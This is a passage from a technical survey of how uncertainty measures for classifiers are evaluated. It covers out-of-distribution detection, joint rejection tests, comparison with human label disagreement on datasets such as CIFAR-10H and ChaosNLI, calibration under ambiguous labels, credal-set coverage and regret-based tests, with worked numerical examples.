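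An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the data before blaming the uncertainty measure. Balachandran also proposes a check that requires no retraining. A leak is likely if a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups separates them almost perfectly, while no detector fitted only to familiar data reaches an AUROC of 0.65. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm on 32 clean sets. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers hard but clean. The evidence comes from one researcher's preprint, but it suggests that the standard benchmarks do not have such leaks.

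### Why unfamiliar inputs should score highest

Researchers use out-of-distribution detection to judge measures of epistemic uncertainty because this uncertainty should be highest where a model has had no training data. By this reasoning, the high AUROC of mutual information in Hofman and colleagues' experiments is evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty well.

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes evidential deep learning, a family of methods that aim for this behaviour directly. The network should fall back on a prior belief when an input is unfamiliar. The paper gives an example in which models sort iris flowers into three species by petal size. One test point lay far from all the training data, at about the same distance from each species. An ensemble of 50 networks and a network run with 50 dropout passes both favoured two of the species,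 although with more uncertainty than elsewhere. An evidential network gave an almost flat second-order distribution, which treats every label distribution as about equally plausible. This is a single point in one dataset, but it shows the behaviour researchers hope to see.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because a model can be right by luck where it has seen no data, and a model that is too simple can be badly wrong near its training data.

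Inputs from new classes raise a more basic problem, because their epistemic uncertainty is undefined. An aeroplane, for example, is neither a cat nor a dog, so it has no true label distribution p* over those two labels. One could count every answer as wrong, but then the error is the same whatever the classifier predicts, so better predictions can't reduce it. The classifier needs a way to refuse such inputs, however well it has learned to classify cats and dogs.

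### The ideal detector ignores the labels

The ideal detection score does not measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose photographs come in three kinds, whose frequencies differ between the two sources.

| Kind of photograph | Share of familiar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs | Ratio of unfamiliar to familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | 80% | 10% | 0.125 |
| Blurred | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Mostly sky | 5% | 75% | 15 |

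If the detector may flag at most 5% of the familiar inputs, it should flag everything that is mostly sky, which catches 75% of the unfamiliar inputs. If it instead flagged a third of the blurred photographs, it would raise as many false alarms but catch only 5% of the unfamiliar inputs. The ratio in the last column is the number of percentage points of detection gained for each percentage point of false alarms, so the detector should flag the inputs with the highest ratio first and work down.

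This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. At any false-positive rate, the best detector flags the inputs with the highest value of

p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

where p_ood(x) is the density of input x in the unfamiliar source and p_id(x) its density in the familiar one. The proof is the same swap as for the optimal rejection rule, with the ratio in place of the expected loss. Because this order is best at every false-positive rate, it also gives the highest possible AUROC.

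The formula contains neither labels nor a loss. As Paplhám and colleagues emphasise, the ideal detector would stay the same if someone relabelled every photograph or changed the loss assigned to errors. The optimal score for rejection would change in both cases.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar close-ups, 40% of familiar blurred photographs and 10% of familiar photographs that are mostly sky. A score that ranks the three kinds by these true error rates puts the blurred ones first and has a detection AUROC of 0.80. Ranking by the density ratio gives 0.90. So the ideal score for rejecting the classifier's errors is worse at out-of-distribution detection than a score that contains no information about errors.

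The ideal detector also depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, which is usually unknown in advance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with a single measurement x. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density rises steadily with x, so the ideal score is x itself, with an AUROC of 0.921. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar data would flag low-density inputs, meaning those far from 0 in either direction, and would reach only 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left would make it describe the familiar data very badly but detect unfamiliar inputs better, because it would then rank inputs by x.

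Low density is still a sensible choice when the unfamiliar source is unknown. If the source's mean were −2 instead of 2, ranking by x would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the density score would keep its 0.855. But density depends on how one describes the inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of how common each breed is would assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's, which doesn't help detect other animals.

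In *Position*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando argue that the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has weaknesses, and that uncertainty about the input itself should be a third kind, called domain uncertainty. A model would estimate it separately, from the distribution of the inputs. This would at least stop researchers from using one number for two purposes, although the density of the familiar inputs is still only one of the two densities in the ratio.

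### The cat–dog classifier and the aeroplane

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and that no adjustment of the score will fix this. A classifier might, for example, learn to tell cats from dogs by the shape of their ears. If an aeroplane's wings resemble pointed ears, it may label the aeroplane "cat" with great confidence, because its training never required it to learn what separates animals from aeroplanes. Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks and found that it labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

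Detection scores can be divided into two families. Logit-based scores, such as softmax confidence and entropy, use the network's output to measure its uncertainty about which known label applies. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far the network's internal features for an input are from those for the training data. Neither kind of score is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data.

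Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label applies, even though the images are familiar. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores distinguished these photographs from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, these scores also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images on average at the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

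Li and colleagues report that every logit-based score was close to guessing on the "striped" class of Textures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this class often shows zebras, which ImageNet includes, so some of the networks' confidence was justified. The results on ImageNet-OOD are more convincing because its curators removed such overlaps. Even the largest network, a vision transformer with 14-pixel patches trained on internet-scale data, accepted between 45% and 56% of those images, depending on the score.

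Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance in feature space had an AUROC of only 0.537. To find out how much a better distance could reduce such errors, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on both familiar and unfamiliar features. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. This is slightly too strong, since a non-linear detector might find differences that a linear one misses, but the oracle's error is a reasonable estimate of the irreducible error.

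A second source of error is that most features are irrelevant to any particular shift. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing these directions requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, which fits the Neyman–Pearson result that each unfamiliar source has its own ideal detector.

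Larger networks detect out-of-distribution images better, but performance improves slowly with size. The largest network's features still left an oracle error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle for every network tested. Some of the apparent gains from scale may come from another kind of leak, because networks trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, have already seen the classes that the test treats as unfamiliar. Among 54 networks, those trained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC than similar networks but nearly the same accuracy.

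**Epistemic scores.** Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty has these problems too, even though it concerns the model's ignorance rather than the ambiguity of the labels. In their thought experiment, a network is trained on endless photographs of cats and dogs, so only one setting of its weights remains plausible. Epistemic uncertainty would then be zero for every input, including the aeroplane, although the aeroplane would be just as unfamiliar as before. They tested this with a network that sorted images into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks and had a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to the performance of an ordinary network with fixed weights.

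The result of the thought experiment depends on the model. A linear last layer has a limited number of weights, so enough cat and dog photographs can determine its predictions for every input. A Gaussian process that assumes only nearby inputs are related would remain uncertain about aeroplanes however many cat and dog photographs it was trained on. Separately trained deep networks may also continue to disagree about inputs unlike their training data. An epistemic score can therefore become a worse detector as the model learns more, but this need not happen with every model.

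Other remedies had mixed results. Adding feature-based and logit-based scores together helped on Textures but not consistently elsewhere. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images, improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on shifted versions of the familiar classes by over 10%. Generative models estimate the density of the inputs directly. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures.

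### When detection is the right test

These objections apply to treating detection as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but not to using it for screening. For example, a hospital may have approved a model only for images from one type of scanner and have to send all others to a radiologist, whether or not the model would read them correctly. An imperfect score can also be useful, as softmax confidence is on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet far sets.

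In this situation, the hospital can often collect examples of the images it wants to screen out and train a classifier to separate the two sources. The classifier estimates the density ratio directly, and an uncertainty measure should have to outperform it. However, the examples must resemble the unwanted images that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

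Most systems need to avoid their own errors as well as unfamiliar inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, recommends pursuing good classification and good detection together. Jäger and colleagues (2023) and Xia and Bouganis (2023) use joint tests, in which the system should reject both wrong predictions on familiar inputs and all inputs from unknown classes. The researcher can mark every prediction on an unknown class as an error and draw an ordinary risk–coverage curve for the mixed test set. A blurred photo of a dog needs no special rule because it still has a label, so accepting it is an error only if the classifier gets it wrong.

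Paplhám and colleagues note that combining the two tasks changes the ideal score. Chow's rule still applies, but the expected loss now has two parts. Let u(x) be the probability that input x is unfamiliar, and r(x) the probability that the classifier is wrong if it is familiar. If accepting an unfamiliar input is as bad as making an error, the expected loss of accepting x is

u(x) + (1 − u(x)) · r(x)

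The density ratio and the share of unfamiliar inputs in the mix determine u(x), and the labels determine r(x). The table applies the formula to the three kinds of photograph from the earlier example.

| Kind of photograph | Error rate if familiar | Expected loss, 10% of inputs unfamiliar | Expected loss, 1% of inputs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
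| Mostly sky | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The system should first reject the photographs that are mostly sky when one input in ten is unfamiliar, but the blurred ones when one in 100 is. A joint test therefore gives a meaningful ranking of uncertainty measures only for a particular mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and in many benchmarks that mix depends on how many images the test sets contain. Researchers should choose a share of unfamiliar inputs close to what the system will meet, or report results for several. They should also state how bad it is to accept an unfamiliar input compared with making an ordinary error, since that can also change which inputs the system should reject first.

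Medical images show why it matters to test both abilities. Researchers trained models on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested them on images that had these artefacts. They also edited the artefacts out to see how the predictions changed. Adding an artefact could make a model more confident, whereas confidence-based detection assumes that unfamiliar inputs make it less confident. Feature-based scores such as the Mahalanobis distance were typically better at detecting the artefacts but worse at separating the models' correct predictions from their wrong ones, on images with and without artefacts. A clinic that chose its score by detection AUROC alone could therefore choose one that misses more diagnostic errors.

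The same researchers recommend using both kinds of score. One way is to estimate u(x) from the features and r(x) from the class probabilities, then combine them with the formula above. Both estimates need checking on validation data, because the sum makes sense only if each is a realistic probability. A raw distance in feature space can be any positive number and would dominate an error probability between 0 and 1.

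## Testing against human label disagreement

If half of careful people would call a blurred photograph a cat and the other half a dog, a good classifier should give it a high uncertainty score. Researchers test this by having many people label each test input and checking whether the scores are high where the labels differ.

### Comparing votes with predictions

An input's annotator distribution is the share of labellers who chose each label. If 40 of 50 people call a photograph "cat" and 10 call it "dog", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and their entropy is 0.500 nats. A researcher computes this vote entropy and the model's aleatoric score, such as the average entropy of an ensemble's members, for every test input. The two are usually compared using Spearman's rank correlation.

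Like the accuracy–rejection curve, this correlation ignores the size of the scores. It also ignores which labels the model considers likely. If people vote 80 to 20 for "cat" and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8, the two entropies are equal. A divergence between the whole distributions reveals the mistake. With p̂ for the annotator distribution,

KL(p̂ ‖ q) = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.832 nats

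If we treat the votes as p*, this is the prediction's regret under log loss.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, recommend this direction of the divergence over the reverse, KL(q ‖ p̂). They argue that for votes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reverse form is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most popular label. This is a mistake, because the reverse form is 0.511 there and 0 when the prediction equals the votes. A better reason to avoid the reverse form is that it becomes infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a label nobody chose, which happens on almost every input with ten classes.

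### Datasets with repeated labels

The table describes five datasets that researchers use for this test. The last column gives the average vote entropy as a share of its maximum, so 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means the votes are evenly spread.

| Dataset | Inputs | Labels per input | Classes | Average vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 small photographs | about 50 | 10 | 0.07 |
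| FER+ | 3,572 test photographs of faces | up to 10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| ChaosNLI | 3,113 pairs of sentences | 100 | 3 | 0.59 |
| POPQUORN | 3,700 texts rated for politeness | 6.7 on average | 5 | 0.62 |
| QualityMRI | 310 MRI scans | several | 2 | 0.78 |

CIFAR-10H adds repeated human labels only to the test images of CIFAR-10. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) reports 511,400 labels from 2,571 online workers. The 50,000 training images have one label each, so a researcher can train a classifier in the ordinary way and use the repeated labels only for testing.

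In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The creators chose the items partly for their ambiguity, so disagreement is much more common than in ordinary text, and a correlation measured there may not hold for typical inputs. (ChaosNLI also has a part with two answer choices, which the table leaves out.)

QualityMRI is part of the Data-Centric Image Classification benchmark (DCIC), which includes image sets with repeated labels. Radiologists rated the quality of each scan. Of the five datasets, QualityMRI is the closest to a medical use, but it has only 310 scans, so results vary widely between training runs.

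### How many labellers are enough

If 80% of people would give a photograph one label and 20% another, the chance that five labellers all agree is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.328, so about a third of such photographs would look unambiguous. With 50 labellers, the chance is about one in 70,000.

Few labels also make the estimated entropy too low on average. With five labellers, there are three possible results:

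| Votes | Chance | Estimated entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.328 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.416 | 0.500 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.256 | 0.673 |

With five labellers, the average estimate is 0.380, which is 0.120 (24%) below the true entropy of 0.500. With 50 labellers, the average is 0.490, or 2% too low. The estimate is too low by roughly (K − 1)/(2n) on average, where n is the number of labellers and K is the number of labels that people might choose.

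When only a few people label each input, even a perfect uncertainty score will correlate imperfectly with their disagreement. For example, if the true split is 80 to 20 on one photograph and 95 to 5 on another, five labellers per photograph rank the two correctly by disagreement 57% of the time, tie them 34% of the time and reverse them 8% of the time. Fifty labellers rank them correctly about 98% of the time. A low correlation on a dataset with five labels per input can therefore come from the labels instead of the model. To check this, a researcher can split the labellers at random into two halves and correlate the vote entropies of the halves. If that correlation is weak, no model can be expected to match the whole group's disagreement closely.

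The researcher can remove the bias by counting the share of labeller pairs that disagree. Two random labellers disagree about the 80–20 photograph with probability 0.32, and the share of disagreeing pairs among five labellers averages exactly 0.32 over repeated samples of five. This probability is the Brier version of aleatoric uncertainty, so she can compare her estimate of it with the model's Brier aleatoric score. The estimate for any single photograph is still noisy.

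Divergences have the same problem. On the 80–20 photograph, a model that predicts p* exactly has an average divergence of 0.120, not 0, from the votes of five labellers. The same average amount is added to every model's divergence, so comparisons between models on the same data remain fair, but a divergence's distance from zero does not measure the model's error.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found that training on the label shares from about six labels per image was enough to improve a network's calibration. Six labels are less adequate for testing, because six labellers all agree on about 26% of photographs on which people split 80–20 overall. Sampling errors average out over many images in training, but they can change the order of individual images, which a rank correlation depends on.

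### Do the scores follow the disagreement?

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families and tested them on CIFAR-10H and FER+. They trained on the original single labels for CIFAR-10 and on majority votes for FER+. The Spearman correlation between a single network's predictive entropy and the entropy of the human votes was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.42 and 0.55 on FER+. The average entropy of all eight networks correlated slightly better, at 0.363 and 0.572. They conclude that model uncertainty largely fails to track human ambiguity.

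They support this with a count of images on which all eight networks predicted the same label but people did not all agree. These made up 50.4% of CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of FER+. Both shares would be high even for perfect models. If people split 70 to 30 between "cat" and "dog", eight models that assigned exactly those probabilities would all predict "cat". Agreement on the most likely label doesn't mean that the networks are confident.

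A single dissenter among 51 labellers also counts as disagreement. If every CIFAR-10H image were perfectly clear and each labeller had a 2% chance of pressing the wrong button, only 0.98⁵¹, or 35.7%, of the images would get a unanimous vote, which is the share Singh and Pakrashi observed. Such slips would produce an average vote entropy of about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the observed average is 0.075, so some images are truly contested. Most images with any disagreement, however, have a vote entropy well below the observed average, which means roughly one dissenter each. Their order by vote entropy is mostly chance, and no score could reproduce it. This probably explains part of the gap between CIFAR-10H and FER+.

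Singh and Pakrashi also report that a confidence threshold does little to remove ambiguity. They kept only images with an average confidence above 0.95, which left 84.0% of CIFAR-10H and 49.1% of FER+. The average vote entropy of the kept images was 0.057 and 0.156, compared with 0.075 and 0.247 for all images. These figures imply averages of about 0.17 and 0.33 for the rejected images. People therefore disagreed two to three times as much about the rejected images, so the threshold is a weak but useful filter for ambiguity.

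#### The effect of the training labels

Singh and Pakrashi suggest that training on single labels causes the weak correlation, because such labels contain no information about ambiguity. Singh and colleagues tested this by training small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained features, once with majority votes as labels and once with the full vote shares. The table shows the Pearson correlation between model entropy and vote entropy, which measures how close their relation is to a straight line. It also shows the divergence from the votes. Both are averaged over ten training runs.

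| Dataset | Correlation, majority votes | Correlation, vote shares | Divergence, majority votes | Divergence, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.130 | 0.284 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10H, 1,103 selected images | 0.353 | 0.493 | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy was the same on the CIFAR-10H images and 3.6 points higher on ChaosNLI. Training on vote shares helps, although even the better correlations are modest. The CIFAR-10H values can't be compared with those of Singh and Pakrashi. Singh and colleagues chose their images to spread evenly over the range of vote entropy where possible, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation.

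Pavlovic and colleagues found a larger effect on handwritten digits. They compared each network's confidence in the correct label with the share of labellers who said they were unsure about the image. Confidence should fall as doubt rises, so the correlation should be negative. For one network on the MNIST dataset, the Spearman correlation was −0.71 after training on vote shares and −0.36 after training on majority votes. They took the confidences from the last epochs of training, so the correlations measure how well the networks fit their training labels more than how well they would predict disagreement on new images.

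A model can also match the spread of human votes better while choosing the most popular label less often, so accuracy against the majority label can't replace a comparison with the votes. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models answer ChaosNLI items as multiple-choice questions, before and after writing out their reasoning. They compared each model's answer distribution with the votes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the divergences of both distributions from their midpoint and is always finite. On one part of the dataset, reasoning lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4% but brought it closer to the votes, reducing the divergence from 0.093 to 0.080.

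### Calibration when labels are ambiguous

Majority labels can also make an overconfident model look well calibrated. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with three clusters of artificial data points, of which only the middle one is ambiguous. In that cluster, 70% of labellers would choose class 1 and 30% class 2, so the majority label is always class 1.

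They trained a network on the majority labels and adjusted its temperature on held-out majority labels. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the rate of correct answers, fell from 3.25% to 1.11% measured against majority labels. Against labels drawn at random from the annotator distribution, it rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Fitting the temperature to majority labels favours confidence near 1 in the middle cluster, where a random labeller agrees with the prediction only 70% of the time. If the three clusters are equally large, a gap of 0.3 in one of them adds 10 percentage points to the overall error, close to the 9.64% they measured.

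The same bias appeared with a real network on CIFAR-10H. The fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full votes, and the higher temperature makes the probabilities flatter. Across four benchmarks, a more flexible adjustment fitted to the vote shares reduced the calibration error against random labellers by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Two of the four benchmarks used simulated dermatologists, so only CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI provide evidence from real labellers.

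Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen vote per input worked as well as fitting it to the full vote shares. This is expected because the log loss on a random vote equals, on average, the log loss on the full vote distribution. A team that collects several labels per input but can store only one should therefore keep a random vote instead of the majority label.

Some researchers object that calibration error makes no sense when people disagree, because no label is correct. Tao and colleagues reply that it still measures the overconfidence a user would experience if a random labeller gave the answer. This defence is reasonable if a random labeller is the right standard for the task.

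### What disagreement measures

People can disagree about an input because it is ambiguous, but also because they are careless, understand the labels differently or have different backgrounds. Vote counts do not distinguish these causes.

In their digit study, Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits on every image. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the images in a synthetic set, whose labels came from a model. If someone meant to write a 7 but most people see a 1, the original label correctly records what the writer meant, and the votes correctly describe how the image looks. An uncertainty score that follows disagreement about how a digit looks may therefore not follow uncertainty about what the writer meant.

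Singh and colleagues note that labellers' demographics influenced their answers in earlier work on politeness. Suppose 90% of one group finds a message polite and 90% of another finds it rude. If the labellers come equally from both groups, the vote splits 50 to 50, as it might if every labeller were unsure. If they all come from one group, it splits 90 to 10. The "true" label distribution for the same message therefore depends on whom the researcher asked. Giving labellers an "unsure" option helps to separate a person's own doubt from differences between people.

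People and models may have different information. Radiologists who read a scan along with the patient's history may all agree, although the scan alone leaves the diagnosis open. A model that receives only the scan should be uncertain, yet the test would penalise it. Conversely, a model's confidence can be justified where people disagree, because it detects a pattern they can't see. On CIFAR-10H, there were 5,044 images where eight networks agreed and people did not, and most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of them. Many of those 5,044 images may be hard for some people but easy for a network.

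The votes are therefore a good stand-in for p* when the system will be judged by the answers of similar people who see similar information, as a politeness filter would be. A tumour classifier doesn't meet this condition if a laboratory will later check its predictions, because the laboratory result is then the label that matters. Disagreement among radiologists shows how hard they find the scan.

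### Coverage tests for credal sets

Vote entropy can only test aleatoric scores, because a good epistemic score should be zero for a model that correctly predicts an even split of votes. Singh and Pakrashi found a correlation of 0.315 on CIFAR-10H between vote entropy and the disagreement among the labels predicted by their eight networks. They count this as weak alignment, but disagreement between models is an epistemic score, so there is no reason for it to follow disagreement between people.

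The same votes can test a credal set in another way. A credal set should contain the true label distribution, so researchers check whether it contains the annotator distribution. Löhr and colleagues use two numbers:

- **Coverage** is the share of test inputs whose annotator distribution lies in the predicted set.
- **Efficiency** is 1 minus the average width of the probability intervals, taken over all classes and inputs, so small sets score higher.

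Coverage and efficiency are both needed, because a set that includes every possible distribution has a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0. One method is clearly better than another only if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Efficiency also depends on the number of classes. If "cat" and "dog" have intervals of width 0.4 and all other intervals have width 0, the efficiency is 0.73 with three classes and 0.92 with ten.

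If the set is a box of intervals, the researcher checks that each label's vote share lies between its lower and upper bound. If it is the convex hull of the ensemble's predictions, meaning all weighted averages of them, she uses linear programming to check whether one of these averages equals the vote shares. The hull always lies inside the box, so box coverage can never be lower than hull coverage, as *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, notes. For example, if two members predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the box contains (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), but the hull does not.

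The table shows part of Löhr and colleagues' comparison. Each pair of numbers is coverage, then efficiency, averaged over three runs. Their own relative-likelihood method trains ensemble members to different stages and accepts a model if the probability it gives to the training labels is at least a fraction α of the best model's.

| Method | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10H | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that output intervals | 0.001, 0.978 | 0.094, 0.999 | 0.188, 0.792 |
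| Ordinary ensemble, hull | 0.298, 0.607 | 0.000, 0.963 | 0.329, 0.611 |
| Ordinary ensemble, box | 0.453, 0.607 | 0.450, 0.963 | 0.355, 0.608 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 0.246, 0.757 | 0.498, 0.950 | 0.500, 0.526 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.410, 0.631 | 0.581, 0.894 | 0.613, 0.417 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 0.851, 0.312 | 0.754, 0.766 | 0.796, 0.261 |

Intervals had to average 0.69 in width to cover 85% of the ChaosNLI items, and intervals that wide give little information about the answer. The networks that output intervals produced sets so narrow that they almost never contained the votes.

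The hull's coverage of exactly 0 on CIFAR-10H is probably a technical effect, because softmax gives every label a probability above zero, and so does any weighted average of softmax outputs. Most CIFAR-10H images have some labels that nobody chose, so the hull can't strictly contain their votes. The box's lower bounds are also above zero, so its coverage of 0.450 must depend on rounding or on a tolerance in the comparison. Researchers should state that tolerance. They should also report coverage separately for contested images, since 35.7% of CIFAR-10H images have unanimous votes. If the box covered all of those, it covered only about 14% of the others.

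Sampling error also lowers coverage, so a correct credal set can fail the test. Suppose the true share for "cat" is 0.80 and the set gives an interval from 0.75 to 0.85. The vote share of 50 labellers falls inside that interval only 62% of the time, and that of 100 labellers 83% of the time. Coverage near 1 is therefore not a sensible goal for a narrow set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), which runs the same test on CIFAR-10H, describes the vote shares as approximations of the true distributions.

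Good coverage also doesn't prove that a method detects what the model doesn't know about a particular input. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) constructs probability intervals from a single trained network, with no extra training. The method raises or lowers the network's raw score for one class by the same amount on every input, until the fit to the training data falls to a fraction α of its best value. At high coverage, it beat the relative-likelihood ensembles on CIFAR-10H and performed similarly to them on ChaosNLI. But each interval depends only on the class and the probability that the network gave it. With a shift of 1 in either direction, a probability of 0.50 always becomes an interval from 0.27 to 0.73, and 0.99 becomes 0.973 to 0.996. Two inputs with the same predicted probabilities therefore get the same credal set, even if one resembles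 thousands of training examples and the other resembles none.

Raising coverage can worsen out-of-distribution detection. When Löhr and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.2, coverage on CIFAR-10H rose from 0.498 to 0.754, but the AUROC for detecting street-number images with the entropy difference fell from 0.948 to 0.582. The lower threshold admits poorly trained models, one of which was only 49% accurate. These models widen the sets on familiar images too, so the sets contain the human votes more often but are much less useful for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

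## Measuring avoidable error, and why the tests rank measures differently

Researchers can use the votes of many labellers to test epistemic scores as well as aleatoric ones. With the vote shares standing in for p*, they can calculate a prediction's regret, which is the part of its expected loss that a perfect model would have avoided. Mutual information and several other epistemic scores are estimates of regret, so comparing them with it is the most direct test that real data allow.

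### The regret test

Franc and Paplhám (2025) described a predictor that abstains when it expects a large regret, and Paplhám and colleagues turned the idea into a test. The regret on an input is the expected loss of the model's prediction under the vote shares, minus the Bayes risk, the expected loss of the best possible prediction. The researcher rejects inputs in order of their epistemic score and plots the average regret of those that remain. The best possible order is by true regret, for the same reason that the best order in the ordinary rejection test is by expected loss. She can also normalise the area under the curve as in the ordinary test.

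Regret depends on the loss. The last two columns of the table show a photograph that 90% of people call a cat. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55.

| Loss | Bayes risk | Regret | Bayes risk in the example | Regret in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | H(p*) | KL(p* ‖ q) | 0.325 nats | 0.293 nats |
| Brier | 1 − Σ p*_k² | Σ (q_k − p*_k)² | 0.18 | 0.245 |
| Zero-one | 1 − max p*_k | max p*_k − p* of the predicted label | 0.10 | 0 |

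The zero-one regret is 0 because the model still predicts "cat", and no classifier could choose a better label. If the model's probability for "cat" fell to 0.45, it would predict "dog", and the zero-one regret would rise to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The log regret would rise only from 0.293 to 0.453 nats, so a method can do well on regret under one loss and badly under another. When Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, the rankings under any two of these losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

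The test also works for numerical predictions. APPA-REAL is a collection of face photographs in which several people guessed the age of each person shown. The median guess is the prediction with the lowest average absolute error. If five people guess 30, 30, 30, 40 and 40, predicting 30 has an average error of 4 years and predicting 35 has an average error of 5, so the regret of predicting 35 is 1 year. If all five had guessed 30, predicting 35 would have a regret of 5 years.

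The regret test and the ordinary rejection test can favour rejecting different photographs. If people split evenly on a blurred photograph and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, its expected log loss is 0.693 nats, all of it unavoidable, so its regret is 0. The clear photograph in the table has a lower expected loss, 0.618 nats, but 0.293 of that is regret. A score therefore does better on the ordinary rejection test if it rejects the blurred photograph first, and better on the regret test if it rejects the clear one first, because a better model would reduce the expected loss only on the clear one.

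Even a model with ideal beliefs cannot reach a normalised area of 0, because its scores estimate average regret and the test uses actual regret. The divided ensemble from earlier, for example, has a mutual information of 0.245 nats, but its actual regret is 0.368 nats if the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 if it is 0.5. Some of the distance from 0 is therefore due to chance.

### Limits on risk and regret together

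A user may want to limit both the average loss on accepted inputs and the part of it that is avoidable. Paplhám and colleagues prove which score is best for this. Let A(x) be the Bayes risk of input x and E(x) its regret. The rule that accepts the most inputs within both limits is to accept x when

(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between ½ and 1. The same family of rules is optimal if the user fixes the coverage and one of the limits and minimises the other quantity. The theorem assumes that the average loss and regret are finite and that the score has no ties. Under zero-one loss there are many ties, because regret is 0 wherever the model picks the best label, and the system may then have to accept a random share of the tied inputs.

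The limits act like penalties. Suppose that accepting an input is worth 1, with a penalty of a for each unit of expected loss and b for each unit of regret. The total penalty for accepting x is then a · (A + E) + b · E = a · A + (a + b) · E, and the system should accept x when this is below 1. Dividing by 2a + b makes the two weights add up to 1 and gives E the weight λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). If the regret limit has no effect, b is 0 and λ is ½, so the rule rejects by total uncertainty, as Chow's does. If only the regret limit matters, a is 0 and λ is 1. The weight λ can't be lower than ½ because regret is also part of the expected loss, so each unit of regret carries at least as large a penalty as a unit of unavoidable loss.

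The order in which the system rejects the two photographs changes at λ = 0.557. Below this value it rejects the blurred photograph first, and above it the clear one. Regret already counts as part of the loss, and the order changes once regret also gets an extra weight of about a quarter of the weight on loss.

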